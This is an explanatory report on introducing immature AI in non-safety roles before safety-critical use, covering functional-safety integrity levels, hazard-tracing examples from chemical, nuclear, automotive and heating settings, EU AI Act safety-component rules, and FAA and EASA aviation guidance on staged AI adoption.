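# Deploying immature AI in non-safety roles before safety-critical use

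## What is being proposed, and what terms does it need?

The companies that run reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, trains and cars want to use artificial intelligence (AI). Failures in these systems can kill people, and most available AI has no record from which anyone could estimate how often it would fail in such work. A common recommendation is to introduce AI in stages, by role. An operator first uses the AI where failure is tolerable, such as sorting incoming documents or forecasting energy bills, and gathers evidence on how it behaves. The operator decides only afterwards whether to use it for work on which people's safety depends, and may decide against it.

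Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a stated aim close to this proposal. The project behind ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) set out to support a "responsible and gradual shift" from uses with low autonomy and low safety significance towards uses with more of both. ONR and several nuclear companies worked through two possible image-classification uses before anyone deployed them. The project also aimed to speed up deployment, but ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

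The vocabulary comes from functional safety, the engineering of systems whose failure can injure people. In this field, "safety" means avoiding physical harm to people, property or the environment. Most public discussion of AI uses the word more broadly, to include problems such as bias and misinformation.

### A plant, its controller and its shutdown

A chemical plant, for example, may have a vessel in which a reaction gives off heat. A controller reads the temperature and adjusts the coolant and the flow of raw material so that the product comes out right. A separate emergency shutdown, with its own sensor, logic and valve, cuts off the raw material only when the temperature passes a fixed limit.

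A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the hot contents of a vessel that could burst. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, takes both definitions from an international guide for writers of standards. Engineers cannot eliminate risk, so they aim for a tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. A system counts as safe once its risk is below that level. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that the level varies with context. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted a risk that no airline passenger would accept now.

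A safety function is meant to prevent a hazard from causing harm, or to limit the harm. The shutdown performs a safety function, while the controller's job is to make the product. Each time the temperature passes the limit counts as a demand on the shutdown, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the shutdown then fails to act. If it fails once in 1,000 demands and the temperature passes the limit once in ten years, the plant can expect an unprotected overheating about once in 10,000 years.

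A safety role is broader than a safety function. It covers any use in which a component's failure could cause harm or allow it to happen, whatever the component is called. Suppose the plant's owner replaces the controller with an AI. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) examine this arrangement in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* and argue that, if the shutdown is independent and well assured, odd behaviour by the AI mostly stops the plant. They class this as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem because the result is lost production.

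The IET guidance adds that an AI outside the safety function may increase the number of demands on that function. If the new controller lets the temperature pass the limit every year instead of every ten years, the plant can expect an unprotected overheating about once in 1,000 years, even though the shutdown is unchanged. So a component can share in a safety role without performing any safety function. In a non-safety role, no credible failure of the component contributes materially to harm, either directly or through other systems and people. Engineers have tests for whether a contribution is material.

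An assurance case (often "safety case") is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The plant's case would claim that the shutdown keeps the risk of a burst vessel tolerable. The evidence might include a hazard analysis (a systematic search for ways harm could occur), test records for the valve, and proof that the controller cannot disable the shutdown. With an AI controller, the owner would have to prove that last point again. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that a case should deliver two judgments: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Engineers may, for example, estimate that a component fails very rarely but have weak grounds for the estimate.

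### Why the setting decides

Whether a component is hazardous depends on its surroundings. Code that is harmless in isolation may hurt someone when it is connected to a valve. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Good coding practice still matters, as does the quality of the metal in a wing, but neither is enough to show that the aeroplane is safe.

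In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describe a hypothetical camera system that a plant has trained to spot fire in an auxiliary building with no safety equipment in it. Someone then proposes using the system in a room full of safety-related equipment. A missed fire there would threaten equipment that protects the plant. The system's error rate might also change, even though the software is the same, because the room may look different from the scene it was trained on.

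Experts can disagree about whether a component is safety-critical because the answer depends on the rest of the system. Winther and Fredriksen hold that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, is not critical by itself, but the National Academies list it among safety-critical systems. Winther and Fredriksen assume the car has a separate collision-avoidance function that works regardless of what the cruise control does. Without that function, only the driver could prevent a cruise-control error from causing a crash.

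### Integrity levels

Some safety functions have to be more reliable than others. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades them into four safety integrity levels. For functions that seldom have to act, such as the plant's shutdown, each level corresponds to a band of probability of failure on demand, and each level allows a tenth of the failure probability of the level below.

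| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one failure in 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one failure in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

For functions that act often or continuously, IEC 61508 uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead. Level 4 means between one dangerous failure per billion hours and one per 100 million hours. Cars have their own grades under ISO 26262, from A to D, with D the strictest. Aircraft software has levels E to A under DO-178C, with A the strictest. Neither set of letters converts exactly into IEC 61508's numbered levels.

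A level also governs how engineers must develop the function. A laboratory can measure how fast a valve wears out, but a software fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The standard therefore also calls for disciplined specification, review and testing, and for more of them as the level rises. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that engineers need orders of magnitude more confidence in the reliability of a critical system than in that of an everyday one, and that a team cannot reach that confidence just by trying harder with everyday methods.

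### What makes AI immature

A component is immature if engineers do not yet have enough understanding, testing or relevant service experience to show that it is reliable enough for a safety role. Maturity therefore depends on the role, and a component can be mature enough for a level 1 function but far from mature enough for level 4.

One difference between AI and conventional safety software is that an AI model's behaviour comes from data. Programmers write conventional safety software to a specification, and a reviewer can check the code against it line by line. Machine learning adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a model makes few errors on a set of examples. As the National Academies explain, low error on those examples does not guarantee low error on new ones. The model is also poor at detecting inputs unlike the examples it learned from, and engineers cannot find these gaps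 by inspecting its numbers.

Engineers also lack an accepted way to quantify the chance of failure. The National Academies describe a 5 per cent error rate as excellent for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, but contrast it with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can achieve. They think statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap. The comparison is loose, because one rate is per photograph and the other is per hour. An error rate of 0.05 would fall inside the band for level 1 if anyone could show that the photographs resembled the demands the component would meet in service. Usually nobody can, because the rate holds for the test's operational profile (the mix of situations a component meets, with their frequencies), and the profile in a plant or on a road is different.

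In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. That same year, the IET found no agreed body of knowledge on what would be enough to assure AI's safety. By April 2026 ONR was describing the problem more mildly, as a possible lack of recognised consensus on methods of assurance. That wording leaves room for methods that only some experts accept, but it does not give a plant owner a failure probability to enter in the assurance case.

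Service history could in principle make up for some of this, but there is little of it. ONR reports only limited examples of AI in operational use in nuclear installations, especially where the AI supports safety-related functions. Existing history can also go out of date, because developers change a model when they retrain it or let it keep learning in service.

An AI can perform well and still be immature. A large language model can write software and summarise a maintenance log, but it is less mature than a bimetallic thermostat, which can do only one thing. Engineers have known for generations how the thermostat fails, whereas nobody can say how often the model would fail to act on a dangerous reading in a particular control room. The model's breadth can also make hazard analysis harder, because the analysis starts from a known use in a known environment, and the developers of a general-purpose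 model do not know where their customers will put it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the customers who build the applications have to do most of the analysis.

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) described the maturity problem earlier. Cummings measures maturity with NASA's technology readiness levels, which date from the 1970s and now run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. She observes that the word "software" appears nowhere in the levels, so people who use them can judge the hardware ready and overlook the code. She also warns against treating demonstrations as evidence of readiness, because a self-driving car that performs well in sunshine on clearly marked roads has only shown what it can do when there is little uncertainty.

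Part of Cummings's argument was that machine learning could not use context to fill in missing information, as a driver does on seeing a stop sign half hidden by leaves. She was judging the systems of 2021, and AI has advanced a long way since. Her point about maturity does not depend on that judgment, because deploying a model that reads the hidden sign correctly still requires evidence of how often it will do so.

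Cummings's main example, the Boeing 737 MAX, involves no machine learning. The 737 had flown for nearly fifty years when Boeing gave the MAX new flight-control software, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Cummings puts the aircraft at level 9 and the software at about level 5 or 6, and calls the code immature and untested. Bloomfield and Rushby instead blame safety requirements that did not address the failure of a single sensor. If they are right, maturing the software required a better analysis of it in its setting, because more testing against the same requirements would not have exposed the danger. On either account, engineers needed evidence about the new function itself, despite the airframe's long record.

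### Staging by role and staged release

Cummings recommends certification before public release, which differs from starting an AI in a harmless role. Staging by role is also easy to confuse with staged release, a common practice in which a software or AI company gives a product to a small group of users, watches for trouble, and then widens the group. The product's role stays the same throughout. If a hospital tries an AI that calculates drug doses on one ward, then on ten, then on all of them, the AI has a safety role from the first day, because a wrong dose can kill a patient. If the hospital had staged the same AI by role, it might have started by using the AI to forecast how much of each drug to order, with pharmacists checking stock as before.

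Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before someone notices it, while staging by role limits how much harm each fault can do. The single ward yields a small amount of experience with real dosing, while the ordering system may yield a great deal of experience with a different task. An operator can combine the two methods, and advice does not always specify which one to use. The trade magazine Operations Engineer recommends introducing AI with possible safety consequences "in a phased manner to build up confidence and experience". A plant manager could follow that advice by introducing the AI one site at a time, in a safety role at every site.

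## How is a role judged not to be safety-critical?

An operator who stages AI by role first has to decide which roles are harmless. Engineers can settle that with a shortened hazard analysis, in five steps:

1. Define the function: what the AI receives, what it produces, and who or what acts on the output.
2. List the ways it can fail. The output may be wrong, late, absent or misleading.
3. Trace each failure, through other systems and people, to any harm it could cause.
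4. Credit only the protections that would still work after the AI had failed.
5. Assign a class according to the harm that remains possible.

An AI at a chemical plant might sort maintenance reports written by staff, putting each one in an urgent or a routine queue and adding a one-line summary. Many people would call this role non-safety without further thought because it looks like office work.

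The definition has to include the engineers who read the queues. Bloomfield and Rushby say one cause of failure in complex systems is that a team draws the system boundary too narrowly, considering only the equipment or the algorithm and leaving out the people and organisation around it. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggest that a description of an AI's intended use should cover which functions go to the AI and which to people, how the two interact, and whether a person can intervene.

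If the sorter stops working, it does little damage, because the engineers go back to reading the reports in order of arrival. A wrong output is more serious, because the AI could file a report of a stuck relief valve as routine. A misleading output might put the report in the right queue with a summary that mentions "valve trouble" but not which valve. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list similar failures for the EU's AI Act, along with drift, in which performance changes over time.

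A relief valve lets pressure out of a vessel before the vessel bursts. If the valve stays stuck and the pressure rises, people may die, so the sorter's error can lead to serious harm. Engineers have to repeat this tracing whenever the design changes, because an added safeguard can create new hazards. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay must also analyse what happens when that system fails.

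Suppose an engineer reads every original report within a day. This check works however badly the AI has sorted the reports, so it counts as a safeguard if a day is soon enough. Reading only the AI's summaries would not count, because the same error can corrupt both the queue and the summary.

The last step requires testing whether the AI contributes materially to harm. Engineers normally multiply the chance of a failure by the chance that the protections also fail, but the chance that an AI will fail is usually unknown. A cautious analyst therefore assumes that the AI will fail in the worst credible way its connections allow, and asks whether everything else still keeps the risk tolerable. The three nuclear regulators give similar advice. Where certainty is lacking, they would consider whether the consequences of failure are tolerable, or whether another independent and sufficiently reliable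 system manages them.

The sorter passes this test and has a non-safety role as long as the daily reading continues. But the daily reading now has a safety role, so the plant cannot drop it to save time without classifying the sorter again.

### Significance and autonomy

In their 2024 paper, the three nuclear regulators set out a chart for classifying AI uses, with two axes that divide it into four regions. One axis is how much a failure of the AI would matter to safety or security. The other is the AI's autonomy, which ranges from informing a person's decision to deciding under human supervision or with hardly any human intervention.

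| Region | Effect of an AI failure on safety or security | Who decides | What the region implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | A person, with help from the AI | There may be more flexibility in deployment |
| Two | Minimal or none | The AI | People may have less time to intervene, and the operator must keep the AI from degrading and control changes to it |
| Three | Potentially significant | A person, with help from the AI | Someone must verify outputs robustly before anyone acts on them |
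| Four | Potentially significant | The AI | The AI must work properly, or more robust systems must limit the effects of its failure |

A non-safety role belongs in region one or two. An AI that dims office lights without supervision is in region two, because high autonomy alone does not put a use in the upper half of the chart. A use can also be dangerous even when a human makes the decisions. Region three may include tools that help people design or maintain safety systems, where an unnoticed error could do great damage.

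In region three, people have time to check the AI's output before they act on it, while in region four a check may be technically possible but too slow. The regulators give AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as their example of region four.

ONR's "gradual shift", described earlier, amounts to a path from region one towards region four. The chart can show where a use sits on that path, but not how significant a failure would be. The regulators state that it does not set out how to quantify risk. Someone must first trace the effects of a failure, and the same paper gives an example involving a use that seems to belong near the bottom of the chart.

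### Less maintenance on a turbine

A nuclear power station uses an AI to analyse maintenance data from its turbine plant, where steam from the reactor drives the generator. The AI looks for maintenance that the station could do less often. It controls nothing, and the turbine plant is separate from the systems that protect the reactor.

The regulators say this use could still affect safety. Less maintenance could make spurious turbine trips (automatic shutdowns without a real need) more likely. These could lead to reactor trips, each of which places a demand on the reactor's safety systems, and a key safety principle is to avoid stressing those systems unduly. The regulators note that existing engineering practices may not highlight this secondary effect.

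The first two steps of the classification would not reveal the problem. The function is to recommend which maintenance to reduce. If the recommendation is late or absent, the old schedule continues without harm. If it is wrong, the station drops a task that it needed. This appears to affect only cost unless someone also considers what could happen if the neglected part fails.

The third step would catch it, as long as the analyst follows the failure beyond the turbine hall, from a worn part to a turbine trip, then to a reactor trip, and then to a demand on the protection system. An analyst who stops at the turbine will record only a loss of electricity.

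The analyst could miss the problem again at the fourth step. The protection system is independent of the AI and was built for such events, so the analyst may credit it and class the AI as non-safety. But the credit is valid only up to the number of demands per year assumed in the station's assurance case. The analyst therefore has to compare the number of trips that bad advice could cause with that limit.

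If the comparison shows that the AI's role affects safety, the station could still change the role, for example by letting the AI propose reductions only for equipment whose failure cannot trip the turbine. The regulators discuss this kind of limit in general terms, saying that operators may be able to trust the wider design instead of the AI if conventional systems restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range.

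### Cruise control and a shared camera

Winther and Fredriksen apply a similar division to a modern car. Its cameras and image-analysis AI build a live model of the surroundings, which four functions can use: adaptive cruise control, conflict avoidance (a warning of vehicles in the driver's blind spot), lane assist and collision avoidance. They class only lane assist and collision avoidance as true safety functions. They treat cruise control and the blind-spot warning as non-critical because collision avoidance manages safety.

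The argument depends on how the car avoids collisions. Winther and Fredriksen suggest using radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and simple rule-based logic. If the AI fails to recognise a lorry stopped across the road, the cruise control holds its speed, but the radar detects a large object ahead and the rule-based logic applies the brakes. The AI's error causes hard braking and may annoy the driver.

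If the collision avoidance instead uses the same AI model of the surroundings as the cruise control, the same error makes both fail. The model contains no lorry, so the cruise control drives on and the collision avoidance has nothing to react to.

In a hypothetical case, the AI misses a stopped vehicle once in 10,000 encounters, and the radar system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 10 million encounters. If both functions rely on the AI's model, every miss defeats both, and the rate rises to about once in 10,000. Cruise control would then have a safety role, unless the car's designers could count on the driver to brake in time.

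An intermediate case is two functions that share a sensor but not a model. Two separate programs that read the same camera may make different mistakes, so one can sometimes compensate for the other, but mud on the lens or low sun would impair both. Replacing the camera with radar does not solve this if the cruise control also uses that radar. An analyst would have to list everything the two functions have in common, including power supply, wiring and brakes, and work out what a fault in each would do.

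As well as being independent, the protection must cover the harm. A cruise control that brakes sharply for a nonexistent obstacle could cause a rear-end collision, which a system that watches the road ahead and applies the brakes cannot prevent. Similarly, a driver who gets no blind-spot warning may steer into a car alongside, and collision avoidance helps only if its designers made it cover sideways movement. Winther and Fredriksen call their example somewhat simplified, and they leave out the interaction between people and AI, although a warning can prevent a crash only if the driver acts on it.

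Their classification therefore holds for a car with a separate collision-avoidance system that covers every way cruise control can cause a crash, but not for cruise control in general. If a manufacturer later moved collision avoidance onto the shared camera model, the cruise control's class would change even though its code stayed the same.

### "Safety component" in EU law

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" AI, and a system can fall into that class by being a safety component of a product.

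A component meets the definition of a safety component if it fulfils a safety function for a product or an AI system, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The provider, usually the company that develops the AI, decides the component's purpose and states it in instructions, technical documents and sales material. The provider has less control over the consequences of a failure, which depend on how the product works and how the AI can fail.

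The European Commission illustrates the difference with home heating. An AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function. But the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. An AI that adjusts heating schedules to a household's habits is not a safety component if its failure would bring only discomfort or higher bills.

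The Commission treats endangerment as an increase in hazard, which may occur when an AI keeps a product in an unsafe state or prevents a protective response. Financial loss and inconvenience do not count, and the danger must be more than theoretical. The Commission lists lane assistance as a possible safety component, even when the provider sells it as a comfort feature, because unexpected steering could cause a collision. Winther and Fredriksen also classify lane assistance as safety-related, but because of its purpose.

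A safety component is not automatically high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's consolidated text, which sets two conditions for AI in products:

- The AI is intended to be used as a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover, or is itself such a product. These laws cover machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices, among other things.
- The product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements.

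An AI system can also fall into the class if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

An AI can therefore be dangerous when it fails and still not be high-risk, because its product needs no outside assessment or falls under none of the listed laws. An operator would be wrong to read "not high-risk" as "non-safety". The label also has little direct effect on cars and aircraft, because the EU regulates them mainly through separate legislation and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them.

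The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed both the definition and the high-risk test. The definition now ties a safety function to the component's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The amended test has three new paragraphs:

- AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
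- AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component all the same.
- A product that needs outside assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health and safety, does not meet the second condition.

In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, EU legislators wrote that the old definition was unclear and could extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified.

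Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the definition as narrower. This is fair for the purpose route, where the provider's intention is now clearly decisive. The consequence route is largely unchanged, and the gas optimiser would still be a safety component. However, the definition mentions property, while the new paragraph on dangerous failures mentions only health and safety. An optimiser that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone might therefore count as a safety component under the definition but be excluded by the new paragraph on optimisation.

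The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) do not settle this point because they quote the definition as it stood before the Omnibus. They would not be binding in any case, and they state that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

The classification has legal consequences once the high-risk rules apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

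Under both the legal test and the engineering procedure, a component can be hazardous even if its purpose is harmless, but the two give different weight to a stated purpose. Under the Act, a system meets the definition if its provider declares a safety purpose, even if other equipment would make its failure harmless. An engineer would look at what the plant relies on. The Act also applies to providers, who may not know every way their customers will use a system, and it imposes separate duties when someone changes a system's purpose.

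### Advisory tools

The EU's AI Act partly reflects the assumption, which people often make, that an AI is harmless if it only gives advice and a person makes the decision. A system for a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions, and meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or only preparing for an assessment. The provider must document this judgment and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

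However, preparation can strongly influence a decision. Suppose an AI lists valves for an inspector to examine. The inspector checks each valve on the list carefully and judges it correctly, but harm results because the AI left out a cracked valve that the inspector never sees.

Classification therefore takes into account what the person would know without the AI. If the inspector also has the full register of valves and enough time to compare it with the AI's list, the human check counts as a safeguard. If the inspector has only the AI's list, the check doesn't count as a safeguard against omissions, and the AI has a safety role. The check can also count for less over time, as people come to trust a tool that is usually right.

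An advisory tool may also fall under existing rules for its setting. The nuclear regulators consider an AI that helps control-room staff make decisions at a reactor. No standard is specific to such a tool, but standards do cover control rooms, safety software and the classification of functions. The regulators would reasonably expect the plant's operator to apply the most appropriate of these, identify where they don't address the AI's peculiarities, and add measures to fill those gaps.

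### AI that helps design or maintain safety systems

An AI can contribute to an accident years after anyone last used it. Engineers might ask a language model to write part of the code for an emergency shutdown, or to review code a person has written. The model is not connected to the plant or running when the shutdown is needed, but any fault it introduced or missed remains in the code.

Three questions from the nuclear regulators help to classify an AI tool that writes or reviews code: whether it can introduce a fault into the software, whether it can miss an existing fault, and whether someone can verify its output by other means. A tool that writes shutdown code can introduce faults. One that only reviews code cannot change it, but it can miss a fault, which matters if the engineers have stopped doing their own review. If a separate team tests the finished code against requirements that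 the AI did not write, that testing may count in favor of both tools.

The regulators list helping to design or maintain safety systems as a possible region-three use, which requires robust verification of outputs. Nuclear standards already set requirements for software tools used to build safety systems, and the regulators say these could at least serve as a starting point for AI. They also warn of common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI system. If one design tool puts the same faulty logic into two supposedly independent shutdown systems, neither can make up for the other's fault.

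The EU definition of a safety component fits maintenance tools better than design tools. The Commission says an AI that detects wear in safety-related parts performs a safety function if missed maintenance could lead to harm. But the Act requires a safety component to be part of a product or an AI system, and a tool that wrote the product's code may be part of neither. On a plain reading, the definition would cover the code but not the tool that wrote it. An operator therefore needs the engineering analysis even when the law does not require one.

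### Small harms multiplied by wide use

Assessors usually classify a role by considering a single plant, car or home. A failure that is negligible at that scale can become serious when millions of people use the same AI. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a smart thermostat in 10 million homes has a fault that turns off the heating on a freezing night in one home in 1,000, leaving 10,000 homes cold. If one in 1,000 of those homes has an occupant too frail to cope, ten people could suffer serious harm. A one-in-a-million chance of harm per home is therefore not enough to show that the thermostat's role is not safety-critical.

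The Commission expects most smart thermostats to fall outside the definition of a safety component, because their failure is unlikely to endanger anyone. It adds that the classification can depend on the product's design and foreseeable conditions of use, particularly where children or vulnerable people are concerned. A provider could therefore take frail occupants into account, but the Commission does not say whether the number of homes using the thermostat should also matter.

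The Act does require the Commission to consider how widely people use the AI and whether the harm could affect many people when it decides whether to add a use to Annex III. But these criteria are not part of the test that a provider applies to a single product.

Wide use also allows many failures to happen at once. Ten thousand thermostats that fail on different nights over several years are a problem for repair services, but if a faulty update disables them all on the coldest night of the year, there may be too few engineers and emergency beds. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an analysis of AI as a service must include how updates reach users, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a defective security update disabled computers around the world.

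Civil aviation accounts for the number of aircraft by setting safety limits for a whole fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a requirement that a failure must not be expected during the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. As the fleet grows, each aircraft has to be safer for the fleet to meet the same limit. A thermostat maker could set a comparable limit for all the homes it supplies, and would then have to reassess whether its AI is safety-critical as sales rose.

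## Why begin outside safety roles, and who disagrees?

An operator who has found roles in which an AI cannot contribute materially to harm still needs a reason to start there, rather than testing the AI for the safety role directly. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows well enough how the AI fails.
2. Some of its failures come to light only in real use.
3. Discovering those failures costs less where failure is tolerable.
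4. What people learn there still applies in a safety role.

The conclusion is that the operator should begin in non-safety roles. The argument also assumes that waiting does little harm, which some critics dispute.

### How strong are the premises?

The claim that AI's failures are poorly known has the most support. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains why in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Aircraft engineers normally start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and check that each set of requirements covers the one above. This doesn't work for machine learning, because nobody can trace the numbers in a trained network to a higher requirement. Engineers also list the ways each part could fail and work out the effects, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to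 identify an AI's anomalous behaviour at all.

It is also plausible that some failures appear only in use, because test data never covers everything and operating conditions change. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Data from service can expose deficiencies in learned AI that testing missed, while learning AI may develop a fault only after months of running. However, an operator can find some of these failures without giving the AI a job. For example, a plant could feed its live sensor readings to an AI and record the answers without letting anyone act on them. The possibility that some failures appear only in use is therefore a stronger reason to expose AI to real conditions than to give it any particular harmless role.

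Failures do less harm in roles where they are tolerable, provided the operator has classified the role correctly. But people learn from a failure only if they notice it. If the AI that sorts maintenance reports misfiles one, the mistake may go unnoticed unless someone reads the original report. A low-stakes trial is often cheap because nobody checks the outputs closely, which also means it yields little information. To learn more, the operator may have to pay for more checking than the role would justify.

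The premise that most needs evidence is that the lessons transfer. Three kinds of lesson might do so:

- **The AI's record.** A long run of good service may suggest that the AI is reliable, but there are statistical limits on how far a record from one role supports another.
- **Knowledge of how it fails.** If a model that forecasts energy use goes wrong whenever a sensor sends the same value repeatedly, engineers can look for that fault wherever they use the model next.
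- **Skill in assuring it.** Engineers and inspectors learn which tests expose faults, what documents to ask for and how to control updates.

An operator who hopes to move an AI into safety-critical roles based on its record depends on the first kind, while aviation regulators mostly have the last kind in mind.

### Who recommends it?

Two of the seven guiding principles in the FAA's roadmap support starting with less critical uses. One is to take an incremental approach. The FAA acknowledges that nobody has settled what evidence AI needs, and that a single guideline for every use might not work. It prefers to let companies and its own staff gain experience on individual projects, with requirements tailored to each.

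The other principle is to "Gain experience in lower-risk applications." The FAA describes a continuum of risk that society accepts, from scheduled passenger flights, where it accepts the least, to experimental aircraft and drones, where it accepts the most. The agency suggests starting with experimental aircraft and small drones. Within an aircraft, it suggests starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects and moving to more critical ones over time. It also says the assurance effort should match the risk, because heavy demands on low-risk applications would stop companies from gaining experience with them.

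This advice is looser than a rule to begin in non-safety roles. An experimental aircraft can kill its pilot. Aviation classifies failures with no safety effect separately, so even a "minor" failure has some effect on safety. For small drones, the FAA says assurance level D, the second lowest, may be appropriate for systems that could cause a loss of control.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a firmer limit. In its concept paper on machine learning of March 2024, EASA states which AI components it will initially accept:

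- If a component learned from labelled examples, it may not include items at assurance levels A or B, the two strictest.
- If a component learned by finding patterns in unlabelled data, its items must be at level D.

EASA set its limit because there is little operational experience with its guidance, and because it cannot yet say how a company would show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limit once there is more experience. Meanwhile, level C, which corresponds to "major" failures, is open to the first group, so EASA, like the FAA, is willing to start above the non-safety level.

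EASA's latest rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07 (10 November 2025), contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's aim of encouraging "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework lets low-risk uses advance faster, limits the criticality of AI at first, and does not allow safety-related AI to keep learning in service. A second proposal is meant to connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. AIN reported that it was due in 2026, but EASA did not list it among its recent work for a September 2026 conference.

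The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body, gives similar advice. Its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* recommends "starting small" and asks regulators to focus first on lower-risk applications. Experience with these would then shape the rules for more critical ones.

The association's members have a commercial interest in this approach because early approval of simple products would let them sell AI sooner. The association also asks regulators not to set higher safety requirements for AI than for conventional systems with the same risk profile, and to add rules only where there are real gaps. The FAA and EASA don't sell such products, so their support carries more weight. But the three positions are not fully independent, because the FAA drew on discussions with industry when it wrote its principles.

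The association's starting point can also include safety roles. It would begin with "low-criticality or safety-enhancing systems", and a safety-enhancing system, such as a new collision warning, can perform a safety function.

The IET's 2024 guidance for people considering AI in safety-related applications recommends a precautionary approach where consequences can be severe and there is uncertainty. It adds that engineers will need alternative safety arguments where AI cannot follow conventional good practice. The same concern motivates starting outside safety roles, but the guidance does not prescribe that order. An operator could respond by starting AI in a harmless role, adding an independent shutdown, or deciding against AI altogether.

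### Criticality and autonomy

People who recommend introducing AI gradually may mean that it should take on more critical work over time, or that it should act with less human involvement, which EASA calls autonomy and grades in levels. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, and its earlier concept paper explains who acts at Levels 1 to 3.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
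|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with the AI directly |
| 1 | Supports the person's analysis or choice | Decides, and carries out every action |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees the AI and can override it |
| 3 | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Monitors remotely, or takes no part |

EASA links Levels 1 to 3 to how most of the industry plans to proceed, starting with assistance and working towards autonomy. In June 2026 the agency extended its draft guidance to Level 3 in a new issue of its concept paper, which it opened for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

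An AI can take on more critical tasks without gaining autonomy. Suppose an airline's maintenance department uses an AI to mark possible damage in photographs. It starts with worn cabin seats, moves on to dented cargo panels, and finally looks for cracks in turbine discs, the spinning parts that hold an engine's blades. The AI stays at Level 1 because an inspector makes every decision, but the possible harm from missed damage grows from an uncomfortable passenger to a crashed aircraft.

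Autonomy can also rise while criticality stays low, as with the AI that dims office lights unsupervised. If an AI at the airline at first only suggested cleaning rotas and later issued them with no supervisor, it would move from Level 1 to Level 3, but the worst likely outcome would still be a dirty cabin.

The first AI in certified cockpits may have little autonomy but still serve a safety function. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that runway-overrun alerting might come first, followed by traffic detection. An overrun alert is meant to prevent an accident by warning pilots that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, but the pilots still decide what to do.

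Advice based only on an AI's level of autonomy can therefore miss the danger. In the Halldale article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, suggests training organisations should perhaps concentrate on Level 1 for now, to build trust and competence. He says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A (where a human can still override the AI) before 2035. But even at Level 1, a mistake could be fatal if the tool helps an instructor judge whether a student is ready to fly alone.

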